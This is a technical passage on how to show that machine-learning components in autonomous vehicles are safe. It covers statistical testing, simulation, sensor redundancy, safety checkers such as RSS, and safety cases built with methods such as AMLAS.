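One reason is that ABS is rarely needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate even their extreme target in 16 days if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. ABS is far harder to test than that, but the tractors in the government study needed it only about once every 9,000 miles, so a thousand hard stops on a track exercise it as often as 9 million miles on the road. Those stops do not test whether it might release a brake between stops, when it isn't needed. A driving model, however, makes decisions many times a second, and nobody knows in advance which of them are difficult.

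Knowing the physics helps even more. The American rule for truck tractors requires three successful stops in a wet curve with a load and three without. Statistically, six successes in six attempts only support a failure rate below 39 per cent per stop. Engineers accept them because a tyre's grip changes smoothly with load and slip, so a controller that works on a full truck and an empty one will probably work on a half-full one. They can also read the program to check that nothing unusual happens between those loads. Kalra and Paddock similarly note that manufacturers can test airbags in a laboratory because the conditions of use are simple enough to define and recreate.

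Pedestrian detection does not allow the same inference. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports track tests of the collision warning in eleven cars, each driving at 40 km/h towards a test pedestrian. The pedestrian crossed from the near or far side, stood still or walked away from the car, in daylight and at night with low or high headlight beams. Results with high beams resembled those in daylight, but results with low beams varied a good deal. Some cars behaved inconsistently between crossing and non-crossing pedestrians, and Hsu found no pattern common to all eleven.

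Hsu attributes the inconsistency to the neural networks, although the cameras and the rules for issuing a warning could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a tester could not reliably predict a car's result for a stationary pedestrian at night from its result for a crossing pedestrian in daylight. Each combination of conditions needs its own tests, and track testing can cover only a few combinations.

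### Starting with what engineers already believe

The rule of three leaves out how developers built the car and what earlier tests showed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Before the test, the assessor states how plausible each failure rate seems, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. But few assessors can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior they guessed.

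Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. The version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only one belief, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal", and a limit on how safe any car could be. Many priors fit those statements, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

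If the test produces no deaths, the worst case is simple. Either the car just meets its goal, a death rate of ε, or its rate lies just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to prove. With a prior confidence of θ in the goal, the confidence after n clean miles is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues worked through a car whose makers aim for a hundredth of the human death rate, while the assessor only wants to show that it is no worse than a human driver. So ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If θ is 0.9, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, which gives

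n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. With a weak prior confidence of 10 per cent, the same calculation gives 476 million miles, well above it. The formula also shows what happens when the assessor is too optimistic. Suppose the assessor claims 90 per cent and stops after 69 million clean miles, but the evidence justified less:

| Prior confidence the evidence justified | Clean miles needed for 95% | Confidence after 69 million clean miles |
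|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent, so most of that confidence exists before the test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. The reduction in test miles is genuine if the prior is sound, but the assessor has to justify the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by the usual methods, and also from how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe.

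The method is conservative in other ways. It never supports a claim better than the design goal, however many miles the car drives without a death. A single death also greatly increases the distance required. With one death, the car needs 3.88 billion miles to show a rate of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion if the assessor had started by treating every rate as equally plausible. In the method's worst case, a car that meets its goal is nearly perfect, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. With 10⁻¹², the required distance would fall to about 2.2 billion miles, although nobody could tell those two rates apart by testing on the road.

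Clean miles in one city can also count towards the testing needed in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all 69 million miles count. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, the car has to drive another 19 million miles in the new city, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The same arithmetic applies to a new version of the software.

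Poor records can undermine even a cautious assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not which kind they were, an assessor might make pessimistic assumptions to be careful. The paper shows that these assumptions may still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

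### Making rare events common

Most miles are uneventful, and testers would like to skip them. A scenario catalogue lets them do so. The testers list the situations that matter, test each one many times, and add up the results:

failures per mile = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile × chance of failure in each)

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the testers want to show that the car crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 staged cut-ins without a crash. On the road, the car would have to drive 30 million miles to encounter that many cut-ins.

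Hsu starts with a list of nine groups of pre-crash scenarios from American crash records, such as pedestrians, lane changes, crossing paths and loss of control. He shows that existing data cover them poorly. Of eight published pedestrian datasets, three included rain and none included snow, fog or smoke. None recorded whether the car was turning or driving straight, although this changes how a pedestrian appears to the camera.

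A catalogue of test scenarios leaves out situations its makers did not think of, and a car may still meet them on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compared scenario-based and mile-based testing in simple mathematical models and found that neither always does better. It also lists open questions about scenario testing, including when to stop and how much risk remains afterwards.

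Importance sampling is a more formal way to concentrate on dangerous events. Testers run a simulation in which these events happen far more often than in real traffic, and then give each crash less weight to compensate. If real traffic produces a situation x with probability p(x), and the test produces it with probability q(x), the estimated crash rate over N simulated drives is

(1/N) × sum over all crashes of p(x)/q(x)

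Say a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 100,000 real drives, and the car crashes in one of every 100 cut-ins. The true rate is one crash in 10 million drives. An ordinary simulation would need a billion drives to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent. If the testers instead make the cut-in happen in half the drives, 20,000 drives contain 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the estimate is

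100 × 0.00002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁷

That answer is right, and it took a fifty-thousandth of the drives. But if the car also crashes, for some unrelated reason, in one of every million drives without a cut-in, the true rate is eleven times higher. The test contains only 10,000 such drives, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the second problem will not appear in any of them. The estimate will then still be 10⁻⁷, with the same apparent precision. The method is efficient only when the testers already know roughly which situations are dangerous.

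Software can help testers find dangerous scenarios. In the cross-entropy method, a computer generates random scenarios, keeps those that come closest to a crash, and generates more like them. After several rounds most scenarios are dangerous, and testers can use that mixture as q, the distribution from which they draw test scenarios. Other programs search for crashes by changing the speed or timing of other road users until the car fails. Developers can repair the faults these searches reveal, but a crash found this way helps estimate a failure rate only if someone knows how often the situation occurs.

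Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test driving software (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, but occasionally one makes a dangerous manoeuvre when it is likely to expose a weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the model nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They also recorded how much more likely they had made each manoeuvre, so that they could correct the crash rate as in importance sampling.

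They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. The comparison is only illustrative, because the researchers measured crashes in simulated traffic, not deaths on real roads. They also tested a real car on highway and city test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. Its brakes and steering were real, but its cameras could not see the other vehicles, so this kind of test provides little evidence about perception.

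### How far can a simulator be trusted?

Running a simulation for longer cannot reduce two kinds of error in its failure rate. The first is in how often the testers assume each situation occurs. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as they assumed, the true crash rate in the earlier example is three times the simulated one, and the testers could not discover this from the simulation. The second is in how the simulator represents the world, including what the sensors receive and how other people react.

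Other road users' reactions are a problem even when testers start from real recordings. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the outcome does not show whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad explain that testers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other road users might have responded. They warn that the result depends on the model of those responses and may not be definitive.

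Older simulators draw each scene from hand-made models of roads, vehicles and light. Some developers now use learned simulators, often called world models, which train on recorded driving and generate what the sensors would receive after each of the car's actions. In 2025, Wayve described GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which generates both camera images and data from lidar (a laser sensor).

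These simulators can produce more realistic pictures than hand-made ones, and developers can change the weather or the traffic in a recorded scene. But they are also learned components, least reliable where they have little training data, which is also where the driving software most needs testing. Waymo has shown its simulator generating a tornado and an elephant on the road, but engineers have few recordings to check whether a real tornado would look like that to a lidar. If a company trains its simulator and its driving software on the same recordings, both may lack the same events, and the simulator will not expose the gap.

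Researchers have measured some differences between simulators, and between simulation and real driving. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2021) compared two commercial simulators on the same pedestrian scenarios. The results differed in some of the safety violations and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. At least one simulator must have been wrong in those cases, and a developer who used only one would not have noticed.

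In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim, Pant and colleagues repeated simulated tests with a real self-driving car on a track. About six in ten of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator is therefore useful for choosing which track tests to run. But because some scenarios that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, its results are far from enough to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles. The experiment was small and used one car and one simulator, so its percentages do not describe simulators in general.

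Splitting the failure rate into parts makes validation easier. In the cut-in example, developers don't have to check a crash rate of one in 10 million directly. They can estimate the frequency of cut-ins from recordings of ordinary traffic, without running the new software, as long as people drive the same way around automated cars. They can then use a test track to check how often a cut-in leads to a crash. By the RAND formula, estimating a chance of one in 100 to within 20 per cent takes 96 crashes, or about 9,600 staged cut-ins. Those crashes would damage a lot of equipment, so it is more practical to compare the track and the simulator on quantities that every run produces, such as when the car starts to brake and how much room it leaves. If the results agree, that is evidence that the simulator is accurate in scenes similar to those on the track, but it is again hard to say which scenes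 count as similar for a camera.

Track tests of brakes also have a validity problem, but it is much smaller than the one for pedestrian detection. Brake tests use the real truck, tyres and controller. Only the track surface has to represent other roads, and engineers can compare surfaces by their peak friction. In a pedestrian-detection test, the dummy, its clothes, the background and the light all have to represent those on real streets, and engineers have no comparable number for how closely the whole scene resembles a street.

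## Can redundancy or a simple checker make up for an unreliable model?

By the rule of three, 3,000 test cases without a miss support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, but supporting a rate of one in a million takes 3 million cases. Redundancy could avoid the need for the larger test if the detectors' misses are unrelated. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would then both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Engineers have good reason to assume unrelated failures for wires and processors, but much less reason to assume them for trained models.

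### Shared causes

A second wire on a different route helps because a stone that breaks one wire is unlikely to break the other. Some safety controllers run the same program on two processors and compare the results, so that a corrupted value shows up as a disagreement. The comparison does not reveal a mistake in the program itself, because both processors make the same mistake.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes both parts fail. If each detector misses a fraction p of pedestrians, and a share β of those misses comes from causes that affect both detectors, then

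chance that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers coincidence. For p = 0.001:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss | Improvement over one detector |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, both detectors miss together about a hundred times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a third detector hardly helps if the same causes affect it too, because the rate of shared-cause misses stays the same.

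The result also depends on how the car combines the detectors' reports. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three voting rules. The car can accept whatever any detector reports, whatever at least half of them report, or only what all of them report. No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. With two detectors, the first rule misses only those objects, but it also lets through the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree removes most false alarms, but the car then misses a pedestrian if either detector does.

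### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers tried redundancy in software long before they used trained models in cars. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

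In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of another program they had checked thoroughly.

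Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99 per cent of the tests right. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Some pairs were much more closely linked. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

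Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some did this by checking the angle between the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when they are on a line, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. Based on the published counts, an average program failed about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently.

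The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment shows that separate development alone does not justify setting β to zero, but it does not give a value of β for other systems.

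Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. Testers need as many cases to show directly that two detectors rarely fail together as they would to show that a single detector has the same low miss rate. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the failures are independent.

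### Do trained models and sensors miss the same things?

Two trained models may have more in common than two programmers, because their developers often use the same public pictures and similar network designs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compares the errors of several kinds of model trained on the same data. On a standard set of small pictures, the errors of two convolutional networks, the type long used in camera perception, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the errors of other kinds of model. Li and colleagues trained these models on only 2,000 pictures and did not try to make them accurate, so the size of the correlations is weak evidence about models used in cars. The pattern suggests that a second model provides more protection if its design differs from that of the first.

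Different sensors should help more. A lidar supplies its own light, for example, so darkness affects it much less than a camera. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts allow a comparison with what independence would predict:

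| Distance from the car | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At every distance, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same object more often than chance would explain, probably in part because small or partly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect. The sensors still complemented each other. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks, because a cone reflects few laser pulses. Within 10 metres, adding the camera to the lidar reduced the share of objects missed from 15.6 to 5.2 per cent.

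The camera also missed a third of the nearby objects that the lidar missed. If the same were true of two detectors that each miss only one pedestrian in 1,000, the pair would miss one in 3,000. Nobody has shown that this holds for such good detectors, which might fail for different reasons. Cao and colleagues also tested research models rather than a commercial car's detectors, and they counted an object as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately. They did not include radar or analyse weather and light, so the table does not show how much heavy rain, which affects both cameras and lidar, would add to the shared misses.

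Good sensors can also fail together because of what happens to their data. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues classify camera, lidar and radar faults by origin in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They point out that redundancy may not help if the fault lies in calibration, or in software that processes the data before the car combines it. For example, if the sensors' clocks disagree, the camera and the lidar may place the same cyclist in different positions. They also note that combining sensors can hide a degraded one without identifying it. The car may then drive for weeks with only one of the two good sensors that its safety argument assumes.

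### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 lets developers use redundancy to lower the grade that each part must meet, a method the standard calls ASIL decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement between two parts graded C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality control). If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, the two parts' grades always add up to the original grade.

Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself. Developers must also analyse dependent failures to show that the parts are sufficiently independent. These include failures with a common cause, such as a shared power supply, and cascading failures, in which one part's fault disables the other. Two identical copies of a program do not normally qualify as sufficiently independent. The original grade still applies when engineers integrate and test the parts, and the limit on random hardware failures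 stays the same.

To split an ASIL D requirement between two trained pedestrian detectors at ASIL B, a developer would have to show that each detector meets ASIL B, which is difficult with the standard's software methods, and that the two do not miss too many of the same pedestrians. Using different sensors, training images and labelling teams would support the second claim, but measurements by Cao and colleagues suggest that different sensors alone are not enough.

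Splitting the requirement into D and QM looks more promising. The learned model takes the QM part, and a simpler component that can override it takes the D part. This follows the standard's recommendation to give the higher grade to the part that guards against the other's failures. The simpler component then has to prevent the hazard whatever the model does.

### A rule that a checker can enforce

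A checker is a guard that approves the path the model proposes, limits it, or replaces it with a safe action such as braking. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide this work among three guards, which monitor the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour.

A checker needs a rule simple enough to program and verify. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS turns five common-sense principles into mathematics, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

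d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst: the front car suddenly brakes as hard as B, while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at a rate of at least b.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). For illustration, let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b 4 m/s² and B 8 m/s². Then

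d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the gap falls below 40 metres, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second, but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the worst case, so a car that responds this way never hits the one in front. The checker can do this calculation separately for each nearby car and apply the strictest limit. It works the same way whether a trained model or a programmer chose the original path.

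The proof holds only under its assumptions, which also determine how cautiously the car drives:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---:|
| None | 40 m |
| The rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 57 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

A crash is possible if the front car brakes harder than the checker assumes, but assuming that the front car could stop instantly would require gaps too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help choose the values the checker assumes. RSS only aims to prevent a car from causing a crash, because the car can't always prevent other drivers from hitting it.

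Independent researchers can examine these rules without access to the driving model, whereas an end-to-end model has no comparable rule to prove. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies parts of RSS, including safe distances for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane.

Several developers describe a similar layer in their own publications. Mobileye includes RSS in its driving systems. In January 2026, Nvidia presented driving software for Mercedes-Benz that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety stack. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a separate layer in the car checks the paths its driving model generates. These publications describe the design, but an assessor would also need to know how often the checker overrides the model and how often both are wrong at the same time.

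### What the checker can see

The RSS formula needs the gap and both cars' speeds, and in many cars these come from learned perception. Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 15 m/s but perception reports 20. The safe gap is 51 metres, but the checker still calculates 40 and approves a gap of 45. If perception misses the front car, the checker has no gap to calculate. The checker needs another source of information to catch such errors.

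Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect each object. They aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. This estimate depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. By a rough calculation, two independent subsystems could reach one joint failure in a billion hours if each failed about once in 32,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that individual rate would take about 95,000 hours of data. If a tenth of their failures had a common cause, both would fail together about once in 320,000 hours, roughly 3,000 times the target rate.

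A checker can use simpler perception, such as the hand-programmed obstacle detection that Salay and Czarnecki proposed. In Tempe, a checker that used Uber's predictions of the woman's path would have repeated the error in them. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while its software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the emergency braking active. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. This was the manufacturer's own simulation of a single crash, but it suggests that a simpler system with separate sensors can catch a failure of a more complex one.

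When a checker brakes for a harmless obstacle, the car behind may not stop in time. To avoid this, developers can make the checker intervene only when a crash is almost certain. It then causes fewer false stops but has less time to prevent a real crash.

### Reaching a safe stop

A checker also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects the model's path. ABS can switch itself off because the driver still has ordinary brakes, a design engineers call fail-safe. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it must be fail-operational, meaning that part of it keeps driving after a fault. That part has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

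A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop if it slows at a gentle 2 m/s². While stopping, it still needs power, brakes, steering and enough perception to avoid other road users. Wood and colleagues therefore list functions for a degraded mode, in which the car continues with reduced performance, and for detecting when this mode is no longer available.

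Random faults are manageable. A backup system that fails once in 100,000 hours has only about a 1 in 24 million chance of failing during those 15 seconds, as long as it was working when they began. The car therefore has to test the backup regularly, as ABS tests itself. Failures with a common cause are harder to manage. If dense fog made the main system fail, the backup has to find the hard shoulder in the same fog.

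The car can also misjudge which action is safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The safest action was to stay still, although pulling over is often the right response to a minor crash.

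A common cause can also stop many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the replies took too long, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Each stop might have been reasonable for one car on an ordinary day, but a safety analysis of a single vehicle would not show what happens when hundreds request help at the same time.

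### Recognising unfamiliar input

A car can stop before it gets into trouble only if it can detect when its model is performing poorly. One approach is to measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. The detector turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a monitor calculates the distance to the nearest lists from training and raises an alarm if that distance is large. Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system, a component that detects unfamiliar input.

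An unfamiliar picture is not necessarily a difficult one, and a detector can miss people in familiar scenes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters. Their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a standard collection of everyday photographs. They then added various monitors and counted how many people the detector found in the pictures that each monitor accepted. All the monitors had the same target of 5 per cent false alarms:

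| Monitor | People found in accepted pictures | People missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Three general detectors of unfamiliar input | 65.1–65.5% | 34.5–34.9% |
| Monitor trained to predict missed people | 84.5% | 15.5% |

The general detectors made almost no difference. The better monitor learned from examples in which the detector had missed somebody. It compares the detector's internal numbers with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two match poorly. Its advantage was much smaller in pictures of rain, snow and fog, where 71.4 per cent of people were found, compared with 67.3 to 68.3 per cent for the general detectors. On sketches, two of the general detectors did better. A monitor can lose much of its advantage in conditions unlike those it trained on.

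These were single photographs, many of them unlike anything a car would encounter, so the percentages do not apply directly to driving. In a car processing ten pictures a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but successive pictures look alike, so false alarms may also come in a row.

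A monitor that gives only partial protection still reduces risk if it prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose a car would crash ten times in 10 million miles because of missed objects, and a monitor prevents five of those crashes. If the monitor also stops the car needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash, it adds one crash over the same distance. If it stops the car needlessly once every 1,000 miles, it adds ten crashes, which is more than it prevents.

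The benefit also depends on developers not relaxing their standards for the main model. Knight and Leveson noted that some supporters of N-version programming expected to save money by making each version less reliable, and that one had suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. If a developer accepts twice as many dangerous misses from the model because a monitor catches half of them, the car is no safer than before, and the monitor's needless stops add risk.

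## What happened when safety cases were built for learned components?

A developer who has test results, a failure analysis and a monitor must still show that together they make a component safe enough. The usual way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 requires one, and the nuclear, railway and defence industries used safety cases before cars had trained models in them.

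### Claims, evidence and counter-evidence

The author of a safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the tractors in the American fleet study of ABS, part of a case might have looked like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If ABS fails, the driver still has the full ordinary brakes |
| Argument | The control unit detects the fault and stops adjusting the brake pressure |
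| Evidence | In 420 of 421 problems in service, the ordinary brakes kept their full strength |
| Counter-evidence | In one incident, a defective valve weakened the brakes on two of five axles |

The last row shows that the claim is false as written. Omitting that row would make the safety case look stronger but less useful, because readers wouldn't see the error. The supplier could restrict the claim to electronic faults and add a separate claim about valves, with its own evidence.

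Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions, context, evidence, and the strategy that divides one claim into several. A reviewer can quickly spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but has to work harder to notice evidence that does not support its claim.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, supported by these products:

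| Stage | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|
| Scope | Descriptions of the component, the vehicle and its surroundings, and the safety requirements that the component must meet |
| Requirements | Measurable limits for performance and robustness, with evidence that they capture the original safety requirements |
| Data | Data requirements and their justification, separate data for development, internal tests and final verification, a log of how the team made the data, and the results of checking it |
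| Training | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| Verification | Results on data that the developers never used, and a justification of that data |
| Deployment | A list of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, a check of the real hardware, and an integration test plan with its results |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector. In the first stage, they set three requirements: the detector must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten frames a second, the second requirement allows a false sign about every ten seconds, so the software that decides whether to stop has to combine several frames.

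The second stage replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how accurately it locates the signs. The detector has to reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels make 1,728 combinations, although some may not occur in practice.

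Translating a safety requirement into a performance threshold is the hardest step to defend. Two detectors can both score 0.90 even though one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there, and an average over frames can hide a sign that the detector misses in every frame. AMLAS requires the developer to justify the threshold, but Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

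The later stages catch more practical mistakes. In the example, the developers have pictures from Germany for a car that will drive on British roads, so they must remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They also have too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones. They repeat the tests on the car's computer because it stores the model's weights less precisely than the computer used for training.

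### Listening for a dry road

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues at Porsche and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a safety case for a function similar in kind to ABS. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, which a trained model uses to predict whether the road is dry. Other controllers use the prediction to adapt the car to the available grip, for example by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler.

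An earlier version needed only ordinary quality control (QM), because those controllers limited how much they acted on the model's output. The engineers wanted to relax these limits to get more benefit from the model, which raised the requirement to ASIL B. The model must not report a dry road when the road is not dry. The opposite mistake only makes the car more cautious, so the component reports "not dry" whenever its predictions conflict.

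The engineers chose a simple method called adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation. Training produces a typical pattern, or prototype, for each kind of road. In the car, the software reduces each new sound to a list of numbers and measures its distance from the dry prototype. It reports a dry road only if that distance is below a threshold.

Suppose there are just two numbers, the dry prototype is (2, 3) and the threshold is 1. A sound at (2.4, 3.3) lies at a distance of

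√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

so it counts as dry. A sound at (3, 4) lies 1.41 away and does not. If a little noise moves the first sound by 0.1, its distance from the prototype changes by at most 0.1. Only a shift of 0.5 or more can change the answer. A deep neural network offers no such guarantee unless somebody proves it separately.

The model's prototypes have the same form as the processed sounds, so specialists could check them against what was known about tyre noise. This review of a model's contents is close to the code inspection in ISO 26262, although code inspection does not work for a large neural network.

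Because the model was simple, with only one prototype for dry roads, it generalised poorly and could not cope with completely new types of surface. A learned formula shifted the prototype to suit the current conditions, but sometimes shifted it towards sounds from roads that were not dry, which made the dangerous error more likely. Burton and colleagues proposed run-time checks for uncertain and unfamiliar sounds to deal with these weaknesses.

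The usual ASIL B rules still applied to hardware failures and ordinary programming errors. The team extended the ISO 26262 process in four places:

- Before setting requirements, they studied how tyres, road surfaces and the path of the sound could mislead the model.
- During design, they analysed how the model itself might fall short, as well as how parts might fail.
- During validation, they checked that the tests covered the known difficult conditions, and searched for conditions that nobody had listed.
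- Throughout the project, they used a safety case in GSN to judge whether all this was enough, because the standards gave no specific guidance for such a model.

Even this function had too many possible combinations of tyre, surface and other conditions to test them all. The experts used their judgement to reduce the number, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. As in ABS tests on full and empty trucks, this was reasonable because the response changes smoothly between the extremes.

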